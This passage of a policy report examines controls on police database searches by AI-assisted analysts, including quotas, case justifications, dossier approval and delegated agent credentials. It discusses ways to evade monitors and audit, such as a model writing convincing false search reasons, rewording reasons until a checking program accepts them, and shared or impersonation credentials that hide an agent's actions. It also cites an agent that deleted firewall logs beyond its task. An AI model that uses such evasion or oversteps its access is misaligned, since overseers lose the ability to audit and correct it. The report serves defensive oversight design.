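These invented search volumes can be compared with ordinary police use in Minnesota. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor counted about 3.8 million police queries through the state's driver-records website in fiscal year 2012. The Star Tribune's *Audit finds common misuse of Minnesota driver data* reports 11,000 police users. If both figures cover the same year, the average user ran about 345 queries, or fewer than two per working day. Officers also reached driver data through other systems, so their total use was higher.

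The auditors found suspicious searches by looking at patterns. More than half of the users, for example, had searched for themselves or people with the same surname, or had searched disproportionately for people of one sex. Some of those searches may have been innocent, and the auditors sent only 78 names to the state's driver-records agency for further review. MPR News' *Auditor* (2013) reports that 88 law enforcement employees had used the data for non-work purposes or for work purposes that state law did not allow.

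Another pattern appears only in counts of searches across users. Police employees searched for one murder victim 158 times in a month, according to the Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches*. The searches came from 110 people at 59 agencies, an average of fewer than 1.5 searches per person. No workable per-user quota would have caught this, but an alert based on how many people had opened the victim's record could have.

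Minnesota responded with measures other than a cap. *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases*, a 2014 update from the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, lists changes that include random audits, better training and a tool that looks for unusual patterns of use. The tool still needed rules for recognising possible misuse, and the update gives no figure for how much misuse it had caught. An agency considering a quota could test several limits with little effort by replaying a year of old logs and counting how many honest searches and how many known improper ones each limit would have stopped.

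### An emergency, a mass-casualty inquiry and a stalker

Suppose a child goes missing at night and the detective on duty needs to check 400 people. A hard cap of 307 would block the last 93 checks, and the supervisor who could approve more may be asleep. A review threshold would let her continue, as would an override that requires a reason and alerts an auditor. If staff used the override routinely, though, the cap would no longer limit their searches.

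Salim and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 74 per cent of staff could override a refusal to open a patient's record. Overrides made up 17 per cent of all record accesses, too many to monitor properly. The 99th-percentile cap would produce about ten overrides a day among 1,000 analysts, few enough for one auditor to read them all.

A mass-casualty inquiry involves legitimate searching on a much larger scale. After a bombing at a concert, police may need to check 5,000 ticket holders. Forty analysts sharing the work would each search for 125 people, well under the cap, but one analyst with an agent would need 17 days to stay within it. The agency could give the inquiry its own allowance, limited to the names on the ticket list and expiring after a week. Any other search would still count against the analyst's normal quota.

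A stalker who needs one record stays under any workable quota, as Robert Josett would have with his 13 inquiries. Making each address lookup use more of the quota does not help much, because he can save his quota for the one he wants. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own design, which restricts how much access an agent holds and for how long but cannot undo a disclosure that takes seconds. An alert for repeated searches might flag a stalker who keeps checking on the same woman, but it would also flag a detective who spends months on one suspect.

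## Requiring a case justification for each search

Unlike a quota, a case justification is required from the first search, so it could in principle have stopped even Robert Josett in Costa Mesa. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from police searches of licence plate records, with some from hospitals. None of it covers AI-assisted analysts separately.

### What a reason can do

Requiring analysts to write down a reason for each search deters misuse and helps auditors, and it may make an analyst notice that she has no good reason. The software can also reject any search without a valid case number.

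How many of these effects an agency gets depends on the form it chooses. The detective who wants to know who owns the car seen leaving a burglary could meet any of four:

- **Menu choice:** She picks "burglary" from a list. This takes a second, but it gives an auditor only a category.
- **Free text:** She types "plate seen leaving burglary at 14 Elm Street". An auditor can check that, but the software would have accepted "inv" or a full stop just as readily.
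- **Checked case number:** She enters a number, and the software confirms that it belongs to an open case before running the search. It does not confirm that the plate has anything to do with the case.
- **Prior review:** She writes a reason, and a colleague or a program reads it before the search runs. The reviewer can refuse, but she has to wait.

### What officers typed

Until late 2025, Flock's plate-reader network required officers to type a reason for each search but accepted any text. Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, told the Wisconsin Examiner about a nationwide audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. Officers gave only the word "investigation" as the reason for about 14.5 per cent of the searches, or some 1.65 million, and typed only dots for another 22,743, about one in 500.

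EFF published a further analysis in September 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*, officers at more than 30 agencies entered "TBD" in over 6,300 searches. An officer in Indiana searched more than 19,000 cameras and gave "LMAO" as the reason. Another wrote, "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone."

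An officer may enter a vague reason for a legitimate search. On 1 July 2025 a driver in Norfolk, Virginia, sped away from police and struck an officer, and Norfolk police ran nearly 900 Flock searches for the car's plate. A new state law required them to give a reason for each search, and WVTF (2026) reports that their entries included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen", "inv" and "123". An auditor reading these entries one at a time might have suspected the officer who typed "123" of misuse, although he was apparently looking for the same car as the others. If the searches had shared a case number, she would have seen that they belonged together.

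Local audits have measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. In Austin, Texas, more than 20 per cent of searches in two of the quarters that police reviewed had neither a case number nor a clear reason from the city council's list, according to The Austin Chronicle. Atlanta's audit flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches, or 0.07 per cent, for further review, according to Abusaid (2026) in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*. The Austin figure measures poor paperwork, while the Atlanta figure counts searches that looked suspicious. The Atlanta result is less reassuring if the auditors read only the stated reasons, because they would then have missed any that were false but convincing.

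Officers in Fall River, Massachusetts, ran more than 15,000 searches in 2025. Five years of logs show that they usually entered no case or call number, according to La Nación's *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches*. The acting police chief, J.T. Hoar, said supervisors were looking for trends in past use, and that checking searches from four or five years ago line by line would be "unreasonable". Maass replied that the department therefore could not ensure that every search had been legitimate.

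Both men have a point, but a department can learn a lot from a random sample. If an auditor checked 300 random searches against case files and found all of them proper, the chief could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one search in 100 was improper. The missing case numbers make this check time-consuming, because the auditor first has to work out which file to open.

Reason fields have been more successful at exposing searches that officers saw no need to hide. According to the ACLU of Oregon, reporters found thousands of searches tagged "ICE", "immigration" or "deportee" in local audit records. They also found a Texas deputy's search for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion. The Institute for Justice (2026) says that search covered 83,000 cameras. EFF found searches that agencies had labelled "employment" and "residency". These officers apparently thought they were doing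 their jobs, and their candour helped the public question what agencies allow. This is a different benefit from catching an officer who snoops on his former wife.

### Flock's menus and case codes

Flock began offering agencies the option to require a case number in July 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That December it added a compulsory menu of offence types, based on the categories that American police use to report crime statistics. Thomas (2025) explains in *Offense Type Dropdown* that free text became optional unless the officer selects "Other" or the agency still requires it. The FBI had made the opposite change in 2021, replacing a menu with free text.

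A menu of search reasons eliminates gibberish and lets software act on the officer's choice. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), announced a filter that would let one city open its cameras to another city's police for stolen vehicles but not for immigration enforcement. According to Colwell, in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Flock can also block keywords, so an officer's search that contains one returns no data from the agency that blocked it.

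EFF objects that a menu makes improper searches easier to hide, because nobody has to prove that the chosen offence is the real reason for the search. A case from Haines City, Florida, supports the objection. Investigators allege that a police officer, Christopher Goodson, searched for his estranged wife's vehicle more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, or about once a day. FOX 13's *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that his stated reasons allegedly included "Criminal Motor Vehicle Offense" and "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under criminal investigation. Goodson reportedly told investigators that he wanted to know where his children were. Both stated reasons read like menu entries, and a supervisor might have been more likely to notice a row of dots.

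Blocking searches by their stated reason also discourages honesty. An officer who knows that the word "immigration" will produce no results can pick another offence and search anyway. The filter then stops only officers who give their real reason, and reporters can no longer use the stated reasons to find such searches.

Outsiders may also see less of what officers enter. Colwell (2025) wrote in an email to customers that network audits, which show an agency who has searched its cameras, would no longer include officers' names, plates or free-text reasons. He said this would protect active investigations and officer safety. Thomas wrote in a post a day later that those audits do include any reasons and case numbers, so the two accounts conflict. Flock Safety also lets agencies remove reasons and case numbers from the records they export for public oversight requests, yet people outside the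 police detect some misuse. In Pinellas County, Florida, according to the Institute for Justice, reporters noticed unusual patterns in audit data and exposed a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

In August 2026 Langley announced that Flock would require a case code for every police search by the end of the year. He called the results from agencies already using the codes "promising" but gave no figures. In Fall River, officers entered case numbers in more than half of their searches that August. This is a clear improvement in record-keeping, but it does not show that misuse of the system fell.

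The ACLU asks why a measure that failed when voluntary should work when compulsory, noting that officers easily got around the old reason field. The criticism is fair if officers can type anything into the new field, but weaker if the software checks the code against the agency's case records, because a false entry would then have to match a real case.

### When exceptions become routine

Flock will let officers bypass the case code in an emergency and will flag each bypass for an administrator. Hospitals have long used similar overrides. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to govern with strict rules, so clinicians sometimes need to bypass the controls on patients' records.

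*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examines the access logs of a hospital whose electronic records system relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. Rostad and Edsberg argue that hospitals should limit and audit exceptions because each one increases the threat to privacy. But they concluded that staff at this hospital used exceptions too often, and in too many parts of its work, for them to still count as exceptions.

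In the study of eight Norwegian hospitals mentioned earlier, overrides made up 17 per cent of all record accesses. If Atlanta's officers bypassed a case-code rule at that rate, the 115,578 searches in the city's audit would include more than 19,000 bypasses. An administrator reviewing that many would probably approve them in bulk, and nothing would distinguish a stalker's bypass from the rest.

Frequent overrides may mean that the normal rule does not suit the work, rather than that staff are dishonest. If patrol officers keep bypassing the case code because the calls they are answering have no case yet, the agency can accept the dispatch system's call number instead. The remaining bypasses should then be few enough for someone to review.

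### Reasons that a model writes

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any search. Given an open burglary file and a name, it could write that the person may have been a witness, lived near the scene or known the suspect. An officer who would once have typed "inv" can now submit two full sentences without thinking about them. Careless and dishonest entries then look the same as careful ones, so auditors lose an easy way to spot them.

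Banning AI help with justifications would be hard to enforce, since an analyst can use a chatbot on her own phone and retype the answer. The agency could instead ask for a justification that is easier to verify than prose. If the agent found a co-defendant in a 2019 arrest report, the justification could be a link to that report, which an auditor can open. A model could still suggest a report that only weakly supports the search, but the software could catch invented reports by checking that each one exists.

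An auditor can also compare the stated reason with the instruction the analyst gave the tool. The instruction is harder to fake because the tool acts on it. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide for members of the public, lists separate fields for the reason, the case number and the text prompt in one type of Flock log.

### One reason for how many searches

An AI agent may run hundreds of queries under one stated reason, much as the FBI's batch tool did. An agency therefore has to decide what each reason covers.

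Suppose a detective's AI agent runs 240 queries about 40 people for a burglary case. Six of the queries are about her former husband, who has no connection to the case.

| A reason for each | Reasons needed | What an auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 240 | Why each search happened | The detective will probably let software write them |
| Person | 40 | What connects each person to the case | The system must know which records belong to the same person |
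| Case | 1 | Whether the case is real and open | One reason covers anybody the detective or the agent adds |

Requiring a reason for each case gives the detective the least work, but she never has to mention her former husband. If she must give a reason for each query, six of the 240 entries mention him, and a machine probably wrote them all. If she must give a reason for each person, she has to make one specific claim about why he matters to a burglary. The auditor is also more likely to see that claim. If the auditor reads 24 reasons chosen at random, the chance of seeing one about him is 60 per cent when the detective gives a reason for each person, and about 47 per cent when she gives one for each query.

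Requiring a reason for each person seems the best general rule, but it does not suit searches that start from a pattern. An analyst searching for people with repeat arrests cannot explain an interest in each of the 800 people on the list before seeing it. For such searches, the agency could require one reason for the pattern and another for each person whose file the analyst opens or whom the agent selects for a dossier.

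### Reasons that a program checks

Software can read a justification, compare it with the case file, or ignore it and look at the analyst's behaviour. Flock's Audit Assistance, introduced in April 2026, does at least the last of these. It looks for search patterns outside an agency's typical use, according to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). FOX 13 gives the examples of an officer who keeps searching for the same plate and one who searches while off duty.

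Techlicious reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering misuse by three former deputies. This shows that the tool can find real cases, but the ACLU notes that nobody can tell whether it catches 95 per cent of violators or 5 per cent without knowing how many there are. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to test it.

False alarms also matter, because improper searches are probably a small share of the total. Suppose an agency's staff run 10,000 searches a week, of which ten are improper. Suppose also that a program checks the justification for every search, catching 90 per cent of the improper searches and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the proper ones. These rates are invented, and a real program may be less accurate.

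The program would flag nine improper searches and about 200 proper ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. Two auditors could still review that many flags in a week. But Flock also plans to automatically suspend users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour. If the agency in the example did this for every flag, it could lock out honest staff up to 200 times a week. If agents raised the total to a million searches, the same error rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms, which is another argument for attaching reasons to people instead of queries.

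A program that reads only the text would also have trouble with reasons that another model wrote to sound convincing. Someone misusing the search system could keep rewording a reason until the program accepted it. A program that compares the reason with the case file is much harder to fool, but it needs access to the files, which gives one more AI system permission to read personal records. The agency could measure the program's error rates by mixing into its workload old searches that investigators had already judged, then counting its mistakes.

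### A lead, a false number and a borrowed case

Three kinds of search show where each form of justification breaks down.

| Form | Lead with no case yet | Invented case number | Real case, unrelated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu choice | Goes through | No number needed | Goes through |
| Free text | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through, but an auditor may notice |
| Checked case number | Stopped, unless the agency accepts another kind of number | Stopped | Goes through |
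| Prior review | Depends on the reviewer | Stopped if the reviewer looks it up | Stopped only if the reviewer reads the file |

Suppose a caller reports that a man in a parked car is photographing the back doors of a school, and gives the license plate number. The officer has a good reason to search but no case. He or she can cite the call number instead, which is hard to fake because a dispatcher created it. A tip that reaches the analyst directly is a bigger problem because she could have invented it. The agency could give her a provisional number that expires after three days unless somebody opens a case or records why the lead produced nothing. Auditors could then concentrate on searches where the same analyst logged the tip and ran the search.

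Invented case numbers are the easiest false entries to stop, if the software checks more than their format. The code that Flock will require must come from the agency's records management system, according to FOX 29's *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash*. Langley's announcement does not mention whether Flock will confirm that the code exists there. Police in Oceanside, California, went further than Flock's menu in August 2025. The department's *Flock Search Procedure Update* (2025) told officers to enter both a reason and a case number before each search. Requiring both makes lying more work, but an officer can still invent both entries unless something checks them.

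An officer who cites a real case to look up an unrelated person is much harder to catch. Software could check whether the plate or name already appears in the case file, but detectives often need to search for people who are not in the file yet. A missing link should therefore prompt a later question rather than block the search. Within a week, say, the file should show either what the search contributed or why the lead failed. Techlicious reports that Audit Assistance flags a plate that an officer searches under several case numbers. That should help catch a stalker who cites a different case each time, but not one who looks up an address only once.

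If an AI agent searched for a person unrelated to the case, its log can show whether the agent found the name in a case record or the analyst typed it. If the analyst typed it, an auditor can ask her where she got it.

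## Two-person approval for compiling a dossier

An analyst who writes a case justification can search without anyone else's approval, and an auditor may not read the justification for months. Two-person approval requires a colleague to approve the search before it runs. An agency would struggle to provide a second person for every search, but it might manage this for dossiers. The evidence comes from rules for telephone records, number plates, secure computer rooms and software changes, and none of it shows what happens when AI-assisted analysts need approval for a dossier.

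### Why approval might attach to the dossier

In a hypothetical example, a license plate camera records a man's car outside a church hall every Tuesday at seven. A local events listing shows that a support group for alcoholics meets there at that time. Police dispatch records include an ambulance call to his address last winter. None of these records reveals much alone, but together they suggest that he has a drinking problem, which he may have told nobody about. For this reason, Germany's constitutional court treated combining records as a separate interference with privacy.

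The number of possible inferences also grows faster than the number of sources. Two sources form one pair, while six form 15, and any pair may reveal something that neither source contains. Most pairs probably reveal nothing new, but the analyst can't tell which ones will reveal something until she has joined them.

The approver should decide before the agent combines the person's records. She needs to see the person's name, the case, the sources and the dates, but not the dossier, because reading it would expose the person's private life to one more reader. Some requests don't name anyone, like the Flock prompt for a "workup" on three people with repeat arrests. The agent could pick the three, show the approver why it picked each one, and wait for her decision before opening their other records.

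British police already follow some rules about combining records. The Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) cover the country's network of automatic number plate recognition cameras. Forces may share their lists of vehicles they want to find, but no force may extract entries from other forces' lists to build a composite list in its own system. When a force links plate data to other software for advanced analysis, it must delete the data from that software within seven days unless a review finds a continuing need for it. These rules restrict combining records that officers may lawfully search one at a time, though they do so through bans and time limits rather than approvals.

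### Three tests for a dossier

Software needs an exact definition of a dossier to know when to stop and ask for approval. An agency could test for three things:

- **Sources:** the file draws on four or more separate collections of records.
- **Time span:** it shows the person's movements or contacts over more than 90 days.
- **Sensitive fields:** it includes health, religion, sexual life, political activity or personal finances.

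The source test alone would cover too many requests, since the detective investigating the burglary searched five sources to learn about one car's owner. A more practical rule would require approval when a request meets at least two of the tests. The thresholds are only proposals, and the requests below are invented.

| Request | Sources | Movements or contacts | Sensitive fields | Approval needed? |
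|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary detective checks a car's owner | 5 | One week | None | No |
| Police look for a missing adult | 6 | Three days | Health | Yes |
| Police vet a job applicant | 5 | None | Finances | Yes |
| Officer looks up his daughter's boyfriend | 2 | None | None | No |

The two-person requirement would apply to the missing-person search, because the officers want the man's phone location, plate sightings, card payments, hospital admissions, earlier police reports and a note about his depression. Few searches have a better purpose, and he could die while the officers wait for approval. The agency could let the search go ahead and have a second person review it within 24 hours.

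The *National ANPR Standards* address the same problem by basing access on the purpose of the search. They class a "vulnerable missing person" case as a serious investigation, which lets authorised staff search a full year of plate data without a higher-ranking officer's approval. Other missing-person cases fall into the lowest category. But a violent husband could use any exception for missing people to find a wife who has left him. The reviewer should therefore check who reported the person missing, and whether the officer who searched has any connection to them.

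In vetting, the applicant has agreed to the check, and the agency runs the same one on everyone who applies. An approver who had to agree to each check separately would soon stop reading them. A manager could instead approve the list of sources and fields once, and an analyst would need individual approval only to add something to it, such as license plate sightings.

An officer who looks up his daughter's boyfriend has no proper reason to search, but he doesn't need approval to do it. If the source test were lowered to two sources and were enough on its own to require approval, it would cover his search, but also a large share of routine police work. Requiring approval for dossiers is therefore a poor control on small acts of snooping like Robert Josett's in Costa Mesa.

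Both the agency and an analyst could easily get around the source test. Many products show several databases on one screen, so the software has to count each original collection separately. It also has to add up everything the analyst has retrieved about the same person over, say, 30 days. Otherwise she could avoid the approval requirement by searching two sources on Monday and two more on Tuesday.

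A manual analyst can also avoid the approval requirement by copying each result into a notebook and combining them there. Software can't prevent this, but it can withhold an agent's dossier until someone approves it. A rule that formally applies to both analysts would therefore be much easier to enforce on the one who uses AI.

### The chance that a wrongful request passes

To stop a wrongful request, an approver has to read it properly, recognise that something is wrong and then refuse. Let *r* be the chance that she reads it properly, *d* the chance that she then recognises the problem, and *s* the chance that she refuses once she has recognised it:

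**Chance that a wrongful request passes = 1 − (r × d × s)**

The figures below are invented. The first approver is independent of the requester, the second approves nearly everything without reading it, and the third reports to the requester.

| Approver | Reads properly (r) | Recognises the problem (d) | Refuses (s) | Wrongful request passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 60% | 95% | 49% |
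| Approves nearly everything | 5% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Answers to the requester | 90% | 60% | 20% | 89% |

The subordinate notices as many wrongful requests as the independent approver but usually says nothing. Training would do little to make the subordinate speak up. If a course raised the chance of recognising a problem from 60 to 90 per cent, the independent approver would pass only 23 per cent of wrongful requests, but the subordinate would still pass 84 per cent and the careless approver 96 per cent. An agency should therefore choose the right approvers before it pays for training.

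Repeated misuse is riskier for the analyst. If an analyst requests five wrongful dossiers and no decision affects another, all five pass about 3 per cent of the time with the independent approver, 87 per cent with the careless one and 56 per cent with the subordinate. The true figure for the independent approver is probably higher than 3 per cent, because an approver who has let one request through may trust the next.

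The misuser may also be able to choose whom he asks. If he can take a refused request to a second and then a third independent approver, his chance of getting it through rises from 49 to 86 per cent. The software can prevent this by assigning approvers at random and showing each one any earlier refusal. Requiring two independent approvers to agree cuts the chance from 49 to 24 per cent, but a second approver who simply follows the first doesn't reduce it at all.

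The model leaves out deterrence. Some people will never ask for a wrongful dossier if a colleague will read the request, and a count of refusals doesn't include them. The model also assumes that every dossier goes through the approver. If there is a way around her, anyone who knows it can get a wrongful dossier every time.

### What British approvers sent back

Real values for the model are hard to find. The FBI, whose lawyers approve its searches for Americans, doesn't record the requests its Deputy Director turns down. Britain has published some figures for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Under the older system, a trained specialist known as the single point of contact checked each request, and a senior "designated person" in the same organisation then decided.

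The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), who inspected the system, published one set of rates. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which took over the inspections, published another for 2017.

| Reviewer | Returned for more work | Declined or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 2016 report | 23% | 6% |
| Senior officer, 2016 report | 3% | 2% |
| Specialist, 2017 | 33% | 0.83% |
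| Senior officer, 2017 | 5% | 1.71% |

The specialists sent back far more requests than the senior officers did. The specialists reviewed requests first and improved or removed many of the weak ones, so the difference doesn't show that the senior officers were careless. In the 2016 report, about half of the requests that specialists returned or declined needed a better explanation of why the data was necessary or proportionate.

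An approver can also return a request for a better explanation instead of refusing it. Having to explain more may make an honest detective realise that she needs less data, but it also shows a dishonest one what the approver wants to read, so he can write a better lie. The system should therefore keep the first version of the request and show it to whoever decides on the second.

In the Interception of Communications Commissioner's report for 2013, inspectors' recommendations about senior officers mostly concerned their reasoning, their independence and how long they took. The report also questioned whether a justification was still valid when an application had taken weeks to process. Delay matters for dossiers too, because a suspect may have been cleared by the time someone approves the search.

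By 2019 a separate body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, was making these decisions for all but the most urgent requests, which authorities still handled themselves. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* lists the office's target times, from six working hours for the highest-priority requests it handled to four working days for the lowest. The office rejected very few requests, because it did so only when staff considered a request so flawed that it was unlawful. It returned most of the others that it would not authorise.

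The percentages in the table predate the office, so they can't show whether independence changed the outcome. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025), the office merged with IPCO on 1 March 2024. The merger may help staff learn from mistakes, but one organisation now both approves requests and inspects how authorities use the powers.

Low refusal rates are common in this field and hard to interpret. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* reports just under 360,000 authorisations across all investigatory powers in 2023. The judges who review the more intrusive requests refused few of them. IPCO attributes this to careful preparation by the authorities and rigorous review by the judges.

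That may be right, but a low refusal rate is poor evidence for it. Suppose one request in 100 is wrongful and approvers never refuse a proper one. The independent approver in the model would refuse about 0.5 per cent of all requests, and the careless one about 0.03 per cent. Both rates would look low in an annual report. An agency could tell the two approvers apart by planting 50 false requests among the real ones. On average, the independent approver would refuse about 26 of them and the careless one only one or two.

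### Approval that depends on the data and the case

An agency has to decide when approval is required as well as who gives it. The *National ANPR Standards* base the requirement on both the age of the plate data and the kind of case.

| Purpose of the search | Data up to 90 days old | Data from 90 days to a year old |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and other "priority and volume" cases | No extra approval | Written authority from an inspector |
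| Serious and major cases, such as rape or murder | No extra approval | No extra approval |
| Alleged misconduct by staff | Written authority from a superintendent | Written authority from a superintendent |

An inspector can authorise a search of older data for a burglary only in set circumstances, such as when the victim reported the crime late or new evidence has appeared. The inspector can also reclassify the burglary as serious, if they record why. Officers on the case can then search a full year of data without further approval, so one signature may cover many searches. The log must record each user's identity, justification and any authorisation, so an auditor can check that the signature exists.

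The age of the data is a sensible measure of how much a dossier reveals, because a week of sightings may show where a car went, while a year of them shows its owner's habits and when they changed. But a stalker usually wants to know where someone is today, and searching today's data needs no approval. The misconduct rule is also odd, because officers investigating a colleague need a superintendent's written authority to search last week's sightings, while the colleague can search the same data by claiming to be working on a burglary.

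New Zealand Police guidance on tracking a vehicle by its number plate bases the level of approval on the legal power being used. An officer with a warrant needs written approval from a senior sergeant or above, which lasts for the period the warrant allows. In an emergency without a warrant, the approval must come from a detective inspector or above and lasts at most 48 hours. An expiry date would also be useful for dossier approvals, because without one an agent could keep adding new records to a file that someone approved months ago.

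### The NSA's unfinished two-person rule

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule. The general idea is that no employee or contractor can reach sensitive information unless another employee approves, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

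In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had fully or partly put in place four of the seven security measures examined, including two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. But the agency had no guidance on key management, and it had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully introduced technology to monitor them. According to Government Executive (2017), the auditors concluded that the measures "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders.

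The NSA's own inspector general was more critical, finding in 2018 that the agency had not properly implemented the two-person controls at its data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reports that a further review again found rooms without proper protection. Six years after Snowden's leak, the NSA still hadn't fully applied the rule its director had introduced in response.

Two-person approval is harder to enforce for a dossier than for a computer room. A computer room has a limited number of doors, and an inspector can see whether one opens for a single person. An analyst can compile a dossier through an agent, a search screen, an exported spreadsheet or a colleague's login, and the approval step has to cover all of them. The auditors' other complaints also apply to dossiers, because approval protects little if too many people can bypass it and nobody monitors those who can.

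### Rules triggered by AI use

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems, whereas the British and NSA rules apply whether or not anyone uses AI. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under the text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" matters because a second person who merely copies the first adds no protection.

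The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are among the most likely users of these systems, so a national parliament could remove the safeguard in many of the cases where people would most want it. The exemption grew while governments were negotiating the Act, according to a Biometric Update report on a 2022 draft. The requirement was postponed in 2026 and is due to take effect on 2 December 2027, so nobody has experience with it yet.

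Even without the exception, Article 14(5) would not stop snooping, because the two people check the match only after the system has run, and only if the organisation intends to act on it. An officer who identifies a stranger out of curiosity and takes no official action needs no second person. The article is better suited to catching mistaken identity. An agent compiling a dossier on a man may include someone else's arrest record, and two people who compare the records separately would have a fair chance of noticing the error before anyone questions him.

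Amazon's retail business provides a disputed example of two-person approval in software engineering. Its website had four severe failures in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that the company would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

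In a public statement, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It added that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents cast some doubt on the denial but don't disprove it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for the company's weekly operations meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the head of retail infrastructure, also wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site.

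NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes that friction as a 90-day requirement that Amazon engineers get two people to review any code change to about 335 critical systems, whether or not they had used AI. If so, the importance of the system triggered the review, and Amazon could have added approvals while truthfully denying that it had added them for AI users. Amazon says it had already made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a failure in its cloud business in December 2025, and that the same fault could have occurred with any tool or by hand.

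An approval rule can fail if people are able to skip it. NDTV reports that one of the March failures, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, came after someone deployed a change without going through the formal approval process. The software apparently let an engineer do this.

Reviewing a request for a dossier is harder than reviewing code. A reviewer can run code to see whether it works, but she can't test a colleague's motives. She may also never learn that she approved a wrongful dossier, because it causes no visible failure, whereas faulty code may bring down a website within hours. Seniority is a poor guide to who is honest, though it may be a reasonable guide to who can spot bad code.

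A rule triggered by AI use also depends on knowing when someone has used AI. In the one AI incident Amazon has acknowledged, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and the company says AI wrote none of the code involved. A sign-off rule for "AI-assisted changes" might not have covered that change. An analyst could ask an AI tool which five records to open, then open them herself and write up the results by hand. A rule that applied only to dossiers compiled by an agent would not cover her work, even though AI had assisted it.

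## Limiting what an AI agent can reach in a database

Two-person approval determines whether an agent may start on a dossier, while scoping limits which records it can open as it works. Researchers have tested scoping on AI agents more directly than the other controls, but the tests used benchmark tasks such as banking, travel bookings and system administration, and none used police or intelligence records.

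### How an agent gets in

A database accepts searches only from an account or credential that it recognises, so an agency has to give its agent one.

The agency could have the agent run every analyst's requests through a shared service account. The account needs access to anything its users might ask for, so a records clerk could use the agent to read files she can't open with her own login. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an example. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. Somebody outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and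 clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

The agent could instead use the detective's login. It could then open everything she can, and their activity would be indistinguishable in the database. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It says this undermines "non-repudiation", the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it.

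A delegated credential avoids both problems by naming the detective and the agent. The usual basis for one is OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing her password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure, which engineers also know as RFC 8693. In outline, it could work like this:

1. The detective signs in and receives a token, a short digital pass that names her.
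2. The agent holds a separate token that names the agent.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to an authorisation server and asks for a new one to use at the database.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for this detective. It then issues a token with her name as the subject and the agent's name in an extra entry, the actor claim.
5. The database reads both names, applies its rules to them and writes them in the audit log.

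The same standard allows impersonation, in which the new token has no actor claim. Token Protocol Explorer, an online guide to these exchanges, notes that nobody can distinguish such a token from one the user obtained herself. An agency whose supplier promises "token exchange" should therefore ask which kind the supplier means.

The invented log entries below record the same search under each arrangement.

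| Access | Entry in the database's log | What an auditor can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 14:02, RecordsAgent, "Daniel Marsh" | An agent ran the search, for an unknown user |
| Detective's login | 14:02, Det. Ellis, "Daniel Marsh" | Ellis appears to have typed the name |
| Delegated credential | 14:02, Det. Ellis through RecordsAgent, "Daniel Marsh" | The agent ran the search for Ellis |

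If the agent uses a shared account, its software may keep a list of who asked for what, and an auditor could match that list to the database's log by time. Matching becomes unreliable when several analysts use the agent at once. If the agent uses the detective's login instead, the auditor may not realise there is anything to match. If it runs 3,000 searches in her name, an alert designed to spot unusual behaviour by people will either go off every day or adjust until 3,000 looks normal.

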